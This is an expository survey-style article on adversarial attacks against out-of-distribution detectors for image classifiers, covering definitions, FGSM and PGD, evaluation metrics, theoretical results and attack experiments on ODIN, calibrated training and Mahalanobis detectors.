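# How adversarial attacks break out-of-distribution detection in deterministic networks, ensembles, Dirichlet-based models and Gaussian processes

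## Out-of-distribution detection and what it means to attack it

An image classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. A network trained to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number "truck" or "bird", sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the prediction. A detector computes a score for each input, usually some measure of the classifier's uncertainty, and rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. In-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data, should pass.

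An attack on a detector is a small, deliberate change to an input that moves the input's score to the wrong side of the threshold. Such attacks matter because detectors are most useful where nobody controls what comes in. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) lists biometric authentication, intrusion detection, autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as natural settings for detectors, and in several of these someone has a motive to cheat.

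### New classes and new appearances

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of digits. Researchers often train a model on CIFAR-10 and test its detector on SVHN, as Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) do in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. No digit belongs to a CIFAR-10 class, so any label the classifier gives a house number is wrong. This is called semantic shift, a change in what the inputs depict that introduces new classes. Sehwag and colleagues define OOD data as data that comes from a different input distribution than the training data and shares no labels with it.

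Covariate shift changes how the classes look but not the classes themselves, as when a truck appears at night. In the usual notation, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) follows, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and semantic shift, in which new classes appear, as independent axes and gives a separate reason to flag each. A classifier trained without bicycles has no class for them. One trained on daytime images may misclassify night images even though it has all the classes it needs.

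The boundary between semantic and covariate features depends on the list of labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) models an image as the product of semantic features s and covariate features c, with the label depending on s alone. Beach and snow complicate this split because they are backgrounds in many datasets but labels in ImageNet-21K. Papers also define semantic shift differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts any change in the distribution of labels as semantic shift, even a redefinition of an existing class, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reserves the term, along with "concept shift", for the arrival of novel classes. Below, OOD means the arrival of novel classes unless stated otherwise.

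The house numbers in SVHN differ from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 in framing, colour and background as well as in class. The pair is therefore an easy test for a detector when there is no attack, which makes a failure under attack harder to excuse.

Adversarial perturbations do not fit neatly into this scheme. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) classify them as covariate shift in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the overlap between adversarial attacks and out-of-distribution detection, because they change an image's pixels but not its meaning. A perturbed house number then has both covariate and semantic shift.

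### A score, a threshold and the models behind them

Suppose a classifier with K classes returns probabilities p(x) = (p₁, …, p_K). A detector computes an uncertainty score u(x) and rejects x when u(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The simplest score is one minus the largest probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. Another is the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log K (about 2.3 for ten classes) when the probabilities are equal.

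A single probability vector mixes two reasons for being unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data: noise, or classes that overlap. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of a fair coin, for which a good model predicts heads with probability 0.5 however much it has learned. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and an image of an unknown object ought to produce a lot of it. For models that hold a distribution over weights Θ, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the split as

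entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information between label and weights.

The left side is total uncertainty, and the terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts. For example, if two sets of weights both give "cat" and "dog" probability 1/2, the total is log 2 and all of it is aleatoric. If one set gives "cat" probability 1 and the other gives "dog" probability 1, the average prediction is still fifty-fifty and the total is still log 2, but all of it is epistemic. The epistemic part is the one needed for OOD detection, and the main families of models differ in how they try to estimate it.

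- A deterministic network has one fixed set of weights and returns one probability vector per input. It has no separate representation of epistemic uncertainty, so detectors built on it work with confidence or with other quantities computed from its outputs and internal features.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, whose probabilities are averaged. Disagreement among the members serves as epistemic uncertainty.
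- A Bayesian neural network replaces the fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights and averages predictions over samples from it. Exact inference is intractable, so practitioners rely on approximations of varying quality.
- A Dirichlet-based model outputs K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, the parameters of a distribution over probability vectors, in a single pass. Their sum α₀ works as a count of evidence: α = (50, 50) and α = (1, 1) both predict fifty-fifty, but (1, 1) has almost nothing behind it.
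- A Gaussian process defines a distribution over functions by means of a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, and with the usual kernels its variance grows with distance from the training points. Exact inference is feasible for small regression problems, while classification and images require approximations.
- Single-pass models (DUQ, DUE and SNGP) put a kernel or Gaussian-process layer on top of a neural network that extracts features. Distance in the space of those features then becomes uncertainty.

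### The attacker's problem

The attacker takes an input x and looks for a perturbation δ that moves the score while staying within a budget ε. There are two versions:

OOD made to pass as ID: minimise u(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x is OOD.

ID made to look OOD: maximise u(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x is ID.

In both cases, x + δ must remain a valid image, and the attack succeeds once the score crosses τ. The norm ‖δ‖ is usually L∞, the largest change to any single value, or L2, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Feng and colleagues give 8/255 as the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Budgets under different norms are not directly comparable. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.74.

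Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate both directions with road signs. In what they call an outlier attack, the detector accepts a perturbed mailbox, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the vehicle reacts to a sign that is not there. In an inlier attack, the detector rejects a perturbed stop sign, and the vehicle does not stop.

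An attack on an ID image needs a budget so that the image's correct label stays correct. An OOD image has no correct label, and the attacker can submit any input, so a budget needs a different justification. Sehwag and colleagues argue that the attacker may need to preserve the image's content, for instance when it is a custom sign placed by a road or a picture that must remain unobjectionable. They add that a budget measures how close successful attacks lie to ordinary OOD inputs, which applies even to images of pure noise, where there is no content to preserve. A more basic reason is that with no limit on δ, the attacker could replace the house number with a photograph of a truck, and the detector would be right to accept it. Chen and colleagues explicitly rule this out by allowing only perturbations that preserve meaning, so that x and x + δ are both ID or both OOD.

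Both directions differ from the usual label attack on a classifier. A label attack maximises the classification loss, normally the cross-entropy −log p_y(x + δ), where y is the true class, and it succeeds when the predicted class changes. An OOD input has no true class, so this loss is undefined for it. Sehwag and colleagues instead choose a target class and drive the input towards it. Zeng and colleagues raise the probability of the class the model already favours. This is close to the reverse of a label attack, because the prediction stays the same and only the confidence changes. To make an ID input look OOD, the attacker flattens the probabilities. The top class may well remain the correct one, in which case the system rejects an input that the classifier got right.

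Sehwag and colleagues point out that a perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class with very high confidence also defeats any detector that thresholds confidence. It may not defeat a detector that uses another score. In a Dirichlet-based model, for example, the ratio of the α values sets the confidence and their sum indicates the amount of evidence, so an attacker can raise one without raising the other. Kopetzki and colleagues therefore attack the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is the score their detectors threshold.

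Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept a perturbed ID input, which affects how to count successful attacks on ID inputs. Kopetzki and colleagues argue in their introduction that people still see a perturbed stop sign as the same sign, so a good model should classify it correctly and stay confident. Yet when they test whether uncertainty can expose label attacks, they expect perturbed inputs to score as OOD because such inputs do not come from the natural data distribution. Chen and colleagues are more consistent and treat small perturbations of ID images as ID. Their position suits a detector meant to find new classes, and it makes rejecting a perturbed stop sign an error.

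The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and any defence. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and must either estimate gradients from repeated queries or build an attack on a substitute model that may transfer to the target. Most of the experiments assume white-box access, since a defence that works only while its design stays secret gives little assurance. But white-box access is of limited use unless the attack is also adaptive, meaning designed against the particular detector under test.

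### FGSM and PGD

Two algorithms do nearly all the work. Let L be the quantity that the attacker wants to raise: the classification loss for a label attack, u for an attack on ID inputs, −u for an attack on OOD inputs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)).

The formula follows from a linear approximation. Close to x, L(x + δ) is roughly L(x) + δ·g, where g is the gradient of L at x. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, this approximation is largest when each entry is +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding entry of g. The predicted increase in L is then ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. For an image, that sum has thousands of terms, so changes too small to notice individually add up because they all move L in the same direction.

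The approximation gets worse as ε grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))).

Here Π projects the input back into the permitted region. Under the L∞ norm, it clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. Some implementations start at x and others at a random point within the budget. The attacker chooses the number of steps, which affects the strength of the attack. Feng and colleagues use 40 steps, and Sehwag and colleagues use between 100 and 1,000.

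Whether the score crosses τ is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so attackers optimise a smooth loss instead. For detectors based on softmax confidence, Chen and colleagues minimise the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ when the input is OOD, which concentrates the probability on one class. When the input is ID, they minimise −(1/K) Σ log pₖ, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. For models that draw random samples at prediction time, Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions and then differentiating the loss of that average, because an attack on a single random draw, or on the average of the separate losses, is weaker.

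PGD finds a good perturbation, but not necessarily the best one. A successful attack shows a real weakness, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because its gradients gave the attacker no useful direction, which is known as gradient masking.

### Rejection rate, AUROC and AUC-PR

The rejection rate is the share of inputs that the detector rejects at a given threshold. Zeng and colleagues compute it on OOD inputs as the fraction whose highest class probability falls below a preset confidence level, so a successful attack lowers it. The rate is easy to interpret because it describes what a user of the system would experience, but it depends on the threshold. Reporting it for OOD inputs alone is also incomplete, because a useless detector that rejects every input would get a perfect score. FPR95 avoids this problem by setting the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass,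 then measuring the share of OOD inputs that also pass.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures detection performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ID input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under attack, AUROC can fall below 0.5, which means the detector gives perturbed OOD inputs lower uncertainty scores than real ID inputs more often than not.

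AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but an attacker faces only the threshold in use, where detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently. For example, two detectors could each have a threshold set to refuse the 5% of ID inputs with the highest scores. Detector A scores 90% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the other 10% below every ID input. Detector B gives every OOD input the same score, which is higher than those of 90% of ID inputs and lower than those of the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at this threshold A catches 90% of OOD inputs and B catches none.

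The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) has the same limitation and also depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of refused inputs that are truly OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector refuses. A detector that guesses has an AUC-PR near the proportion of OOD inputs, not near 0.5. The AUC-PR also cannot fall to zero. If ID and OOD inputs are equally numerous, the worst possible ranking still gives 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31; if one input in four is OOD, the minimum is about 0.14. A score of 0.31 can therefore mean a mediocre detector or one whose ranking an attack has completely reversed, depending on the proportion of OOD inputs. The score also depends on which class is positive, and papers differ on this. Kopetzki and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, while Karunanayake and colleagues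 count ID inputs as positive.

Kopetzki and colleagues used areas under curves in their attack experiments to avoid setting thresholds. They had to set thresholds for their certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a budget can change the decision, because the decision depends on a threshold.

### How the two fields met

Research on adversarial examples began around 2013 and for years focused on making classifiers mislabel ID images. Researchers working on OOD detection, meanwhile, tested their methods on unmodified images. Sehwag and colleagues described this gap in 2019 and attacked detectors on deterministic networks. Grosse and colleagues had already attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of Gaussian-process classifiers in 2018.

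Later claims to priority suggest that the groups read little of one another's work. Chen and colleagues believed in 2020 that they were the first to consider perturbed ID inputs against OOD detectors. Kopetzki and colleagues, who attacked Dirichlet-based models in both directions, wrote that year that they were the first to target uncertainty estimates such as differential entropy. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues extended the attacks to deep ensembles and to kernel and Gaussian-process outputs, and credited the idea of attacking uncertainty to a 2021 paper. In 2024, Karunanayake and colleagues found that most work still stayed within one field or the other.

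Experiments of this sort can show that a detector is weak but not that it is strong, so researchers also use other kinds of evidence. Mathematical results help explain why a network's confidence can be manipulated. Certificates, as in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), guarantee a minimum AUROC under attack. This is a lower bound on the detector's worst-case AUROC, while the AUROC under the best known attack is an upper bound. Chen and colleagues trained detectors on perturbed in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs to see how much robustness they could gain. Feng and colleagues checked the published code behind earlier claims that Bayesian neural networks resist attack, and found errors that had made the attacks too weak.

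## Mathematical results on why confidence can be manipulated

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

A linear classifier shows how much confidence an attacker can gain from one FGSM step. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a margin z = w·x + b from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10-sized image and gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An OOD image with a margin of 1 gets a confidence of 0.73, so a detector that requires 0.9 rejects it.

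Here the gradient of the margin is w itself, so the step raises the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write this as ε times the number of inputs times the mean absolute weight. With a mean of 0.02 and a budget of 8/255, that is 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93. The margin rises to 2.93, the confidence to about 0.95, and the image passes. A budget of 5/255 would already do, because a confidence of 0.9 needs a margin of only about 2.20. (Values already at the edge of the pixel range cannot move outwards, so 1.93 is the most the attacker can gain.)

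The same calculation applies when an attack lowers confidence. If an in-distribution image's margin falls from 3 to 1.07, its confidence falls from 0.95 to about 0.74, and the detector rejects it.

Random noise of the same size as the attack barely changes the margin, because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.02 and each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the margin typically shifts by about 0.035. The attack's effect grows with the number of inputs n, while the effect of noise grows only with √n. A detector that is stable under sensor noise can therefore still fail under attack.

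### From linear models to deep networks

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w, and it varies with the input. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which compute max(0, t). While the same units stay active, the network is an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant). The input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own affine function. Within one region, the calculation above is exact. Once a perturbation crosses into another region, the attacker has to recompute the gradient, as PGD does at every step.

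Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks are too linear to resist adversarial perturbations, partly because designers choose units like ReLU to make optimisation easier. A single gradient step with ε = 0.1 made their convolutional network mislabel 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong label. The attack was designed to change labels, but inputs like these would also pass most confidence thresholds.

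*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this linear explanation. Its method finds every linear region that a straight line through the input space crosses. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which one affine function covers both images. But the number of crossings does not measure how much the gradient changes at each one.

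Results on networks with random weights suggest that the gradient can change very little near an input. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that, in random networks whose layers shrink sharply in width, following the gradient for a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d usually flips the sign of the output, where d is the number of inputs. For d = 3,072, that distance is 1.8% of the image's L2 norm, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one step is enough for two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any constant depth and a wide range of layer widths. Its proof shows that the gradient hardly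 changes within a large ball around x, even though individual units switch on and off.

These theorems hold for any fixed non-zero input, including OOD images. If the output is a two-class margin, the margin must pass through zero, where uncertainty is highest, before a perturbation can flip its sign. A nearly constant gradient also lets the attacker perturb the input in the opposite direction to increase the margin.

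These results have limited bearing on any particular trained classifier, though. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires layers wider than a power of log(width) whose exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers, and no network in use comes close to that width. They also proved that very deep random networks compute nearly constant functions, which rules out such attacks, and they left open whether trained networks stay close to linear.

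### High confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for almost every input x, a ReLU network's confidence at s·x approaches 1 as the scaling factor s grows. The result applies to trained networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, max or average pooling, and a linear output layer. It also requires that no linear region of the network gives two classes identical weights, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

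The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. Each region is convex, so the ray can't re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. In that region, every class score, or logit, is a straight-line function of s. The lead of the class with the largest slope grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, with two classes and a lead of 0.5s − 1, the confidence is 0.98 at s = 10 and 0.9999 at s = 20. The result holds for "almost every" input because ties for the largest slope occur only on a set of inputs with measure zero.

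Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, but confidence still approaches 1, only farther along the ray. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can recognise these inputs as OOD. This conclusion goes a little beyond the theorem, which concerns confidence. Some logits also grow without bound along the ray, so a detector could reject inputs whose logits are larger than any seen in training.

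The theorem also needs room to scale, and pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the construction on images of uniform noise. They scaled each one until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped it back into the valid pixel range. Separately, they ran 200 steps of PGD on smoothed noise images to raise confidence, with a budget of 0.3 under the L∞ norm. The results for normally trained networks were:

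| Training data | Median scaling factor | Clipped images with confidence above 95% | AUROC, smoothed noise | AUROC, attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.998 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 0.827 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Overconfidence can persist after clipping, but the scaled images are not small perturbations of the originals. At the CIFAR-10 median, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, and some values change by more than 220 on the 0–255 scale. The PGD attack is closer to the problem an attacker faces, although its perturbation budget is nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

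### Guarantees far from the data and around a given image

Some models provably avoid the ReLU problem. Hein and colleagues give the example of a radial basis function (RBF) network, which computes its class scores from terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training point xₗ. Far from all the training points every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and so are the probabilities. In a network with K classes, each probability lies within η of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

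r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kη)),

where A measures how much the classes' coefficients differ. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that approximate Gaussian distributions over the weights fix the problem in ReLU networks too. The variance of a Gaussian process on raw inputs has a similar property.

An attack on a given OOD image calls for a different guarantee. The two can be written as follows:

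Far from the data: confidence(x) ≤ c for every x at distance r or more from the training data.

Around a given image: confidence(x + δ) ≤ c for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first guarantee helps against an attack on x only if the whole ball around x lies farther than r from the data, and many OOD images are too close to the data for that. For example, with K = 10, η = 0.1 and A = 100, the RBF bound limits confidence to 0.2 beyond r, where r is 22.3 for γ = 0.01 and 70.5 for γ = 0.001. Valid images of CIFAR-10 size are at most 55.4 apart, so with γ = 0.001 the guarantee covers none of them.

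The second guarantee does not imply the first either, because it covers only the balls someone has checked. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* illustrates both mismatches with a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee and classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. CCU, a model with guaranteed low confidence far from the data, became overconfident after a change of at most 0.01 to each pixel value. A GOOD model's confidence provably stayed below 22.7% for all changes within that limit. But GOOD models are ReLU networks, so by the theorem of Hein and colleagues they can still be overconfident far from the data.

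A network can also have low confidence on an OOD image but high confidence on images near it. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probabilities to all ten classes on noise images. On new noise, its mean confidence was 0.10 and its AUROC was 1.000. After PGD with the same budget of 0.3, its mean confidence on noise rose to 0.985 and its AUROC fell to 0.032.

### From detecting perturbed inputs to classifying them

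It might seem easier to notice that someone has tampered with an image than to work out its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are equally hard in one sense. In his setting, a detector either outputs a class or rejects the input. It is robust at distance ε on an image x with label y if it meets two conditions:

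- it labels the unperturbed x as y;
- for every input within ε of x, it either outputs y or rejects.

Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on the input x̂ and outputs any label the detector returns. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for a point within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and outputs that point's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

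Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search always finds an accepted point, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted point within ε/2 of x̂ lies within ε of x, by the triangle inequality, so the detector must label it y. The argument works for any metric. It resembles the standard fact that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

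The classifier is impractical because it must search a ball around each input for a point the detector accepts. For 8-bit images of CIFAR-10 size, a ball of radius 4/255 can contain up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images. Gradient methods may find an accepted point, but the detector is a non-convex function, so a failed search does not prove that none exists. The construction uses the trained detector unchanged, so it needs no new training data. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an equally impractical detector robust at ε.

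Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against L2 attacks of size 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detection defences he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

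The claims could still be true, because unlimited computation at prediction time could conceivably provide robustness. Tramèr doubts this because adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and fall short only on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. Results from certified defences fit his account well, with a certified detector reaching 37% at 8/255 and a certified classifier 39% at 4/255.

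### What carries over to OOD detection

Tramèr's setting has no OOD inputs, and he counts rejecting a perturbed ID image as a success for the detector. A detector that rejected every perturbed stop sign would be perfectly robust by his definition, but Chen and colleagues would count each rejection as a successful inlier attack.

A detector that has to resist both directions of attack must accept everything within ε of an ID image and reject everything within ε of an OOD image. This is robust classification at the full budget, with ID and OOD as the two classes, so no reduction is necessary.

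Some detectors are designed only to stop OOD images from passing as ID. Tramèr's theorem does not cover them, but his argument can be adapted to them. Suppose a detector accepts unperturbed ID images and rejects everything within ε of an OOD image. A second detector can search around each input and accept it if the first detector accepts any point within ε/2. It accepts an ID image moved by at most ε/2 because the unperturbed image is within the search radius. It rejects an OOD image moved by at most ε/2 because every point searched is within ε of the original, where the first detector rejects everything. A detector that withstands perturbations of OOD images up to 8/255 can therefore be turned into one that withstands perturbations of both ID and OOD images up to 4/255, if we ignore the computation the search requires. Feng and colleagues take Tramèr's result to mean that claims about detecting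 adversarial examples deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust classification, and the same applies to claims of robust OOD detection.

### Newer results on the limits of detection

Robustness in both directions also requires ID and OOD images to be far enough apart. If an ID image and an OOD image lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where the detector must give them the same score. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) studies detection without an attacker, where error-free detection is already impossible in general if the two distributions overlap. An attacker makes this worse because inputs that are only close together then count as overlapping. The paper also extends the no-free-lunch theorem, a classic argument that no learning method works on every problem, to OOD detection.

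The role of data has become less clear since Tramèr wrote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) studies PAC learning, which counts the examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability, whatever the data distribution. It shows that, in the worst case, robust learning of two-class problems needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the work Tramèr cites, which shows that robustness takes more data for one family of Gaussian distributions, because a problem can be much easier than the worst case without an attacker and lose that advantage with one. Some of these bounds also measure error relative to the best rule in a given class, and that rule may do badly under attack. The guarantee also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, while an OOD detector has to reject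 kinds of input it never saw in training.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detecting an attack with answering correctly despite it. The two defences are equivalent for classification, in line with Tramèr, but not for some generative tasks.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how a valid certificate can fail to protect against the attacker's main goal. Its detector, WARDEN, updates itself in use with the outliers it identifies, and its certificate limits how often it rejects ID inputs. In a stress test, an attacker moved each outlier part of the way towards its nearest neighbour in a reserved set of ID examples. The average false-alarm rate fell from 0.058 to 0.045, consistent with the certificate, but the share of outliers caught fell from 0.615 to 0.216 when the attacker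 moved them a quarter of the way, and to 0.004 at three quarters. The attacker moved the outliers in the detector's feature space, so there may be no real images that produce the altered features. An outlier moved three quarters of the way to an ID example may also hardly count as an outlier, though this objection is weaker for the drop at one quarter.

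## Attack experiments on deterministic classifiers

The 2019 and 2020 attack experiments on deterministic networks concentrated on four detectors, three that use the softmax probabilities and one that uses internal features. All four compute a confidence score S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs, and reject x when S(x) falls below a threshold. The uncertainty score u(x) defined earlier is −S(x).

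### How the detectors compute their scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline scores an input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z₁, …, z_K are the network's K logits. To get an OOD image accepted, Sehwag and colleagues pick a class t and minimise −log p_t(x + δ). Chen and colleagues use the losses given earlier for the two directions. For OOD images they minimise the entropy, which lets the attack settle on any class.

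ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017, adds two steps to MSP. The first is temperature scaling with a constant T. With T = 1000, the value in both sets of experiments, all the probabilities are close to 1/K and the score is approximately

S(x) ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z̄)/(K·T),

where z̄ is the average logit. ODIN therefore measures how far the top logit stands above the average, a difference that the ordinary softmax hides once it is large. Suppose the top logit of ten leads each of the others by 10. The ordinary confidence is 0.9996, and doubling the lead to 20 raises it by only 0.0004. With T = 1000, the two scores are 0.1009 and 0.1018. That is a small gap, but most of the range of scores is equally compressed, so a threshold can separate them.

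The second step is input preprocessing. ODIN takes an FGSM step that raises its own score,

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log S(x)),

and then scores x̃ instead of x. ID inputs tend to gain more from this step than OOD inputs. Both groups used η = 0.0014 on CIFAR-10, about a third of one colour step out of 255.

An attack built for ODIN would minimise −log S(x̃), which includes the temperature and preprocessing. Both groups instead attacked the ordinary softmax probabilities. This can still work because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can keep increasing the gap between the top logit and the others after the softmax confidence is close to 1.

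Confidence-calibrated training, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the network and keeps the MSP score. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

−log p_y(x) on training images + β · KL(uniform ‖ p(x)) on artificial OOD images.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when every class has the same probability, so the second term trains the network to make maximally uncertain predictions for the artificial images. A generative adversarial network learns to synthesise these images, which Sehwag and colleagues describe as lying on the boundary between classes. The attacker's loss is the same as for MSP.

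The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not use the probabilities at all. For each layer ℓ it computes the mean feature vector μ of every class c and a covariance matrix Σ from the training images. It then measures how far the features f(x) of a new input lie from the nearest class mean:

M_ℓ(x) = max over c of −(f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c).

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, uncorrelated direction, a shift of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first and 100 in the second. A logistic regression then combines the layers into a probability that the input is ID:

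p_ID(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x) + b))).

Chen and colleagues attack this regression by maximising its own classification loss, which is −log(1 − p_ID) for an OOD image and −log p_ID for an ID image. Their attack omits the ODIN-style input preprocessing that the full detector uses.

### Attacks that aim for high confidence

Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN on a DenseNet with 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and calibrated training on a VGG13 with 80.1% accuracy. Both are convolutional networks. They set each threshold so that 95% of ID inputs passed. For each OOD image, they picked a random target class other than the network's original prediction, then ran PGD towards it for 100 steps, with L∞ budgets of 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. The OOD images came from the labelled photograph collections ImageNet and VOC12, 10,000 Internet photographs, the handwritten digits of MNIST and Gaussian noise.

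The detectors caught close to 85% of unmodified OOD inputs, and ODIN caught more than 78% on every dataset. The table gives the percentage of perturbed OOD inputs that the detectors missed.

| Starting images | ODIN, ε = 8 | ODIN, ε = 16 | Calibrated, ε = 8 | Calibrated, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| VOC12 | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
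| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

ODIN fails almost completely at the larger budget on everything except noise. Its apparent strength on noise comes from the DenseNet it was tested with. When Sehwag and colleagues used a wide residual network instead, ODIN missed close to 100% of perturbed noise images.

These miss rates may also understate what an attacker could do. Sehwag and colleagues chose random target classes because they also wanted the classifier to make a specific mistake. An attacker who only wants the image accepted can target whichever class is easiest to reach, and can include ODIN's temperature and preprocessing in the loss.

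The calibrated classifier appears much stronger, missing less than half of the perturbed images from every source. But doubling the perturbation budget hardly changed its results, and Sehwag and colleagues found that the miss rate did not approach 100% even with an unlimited budget. A perfect attack with no limit would always succeed, because it could turn any image into a CIFAR-10 photograph that the detector accepts. The attack must therefore have failed to find perturbations that would have worked.

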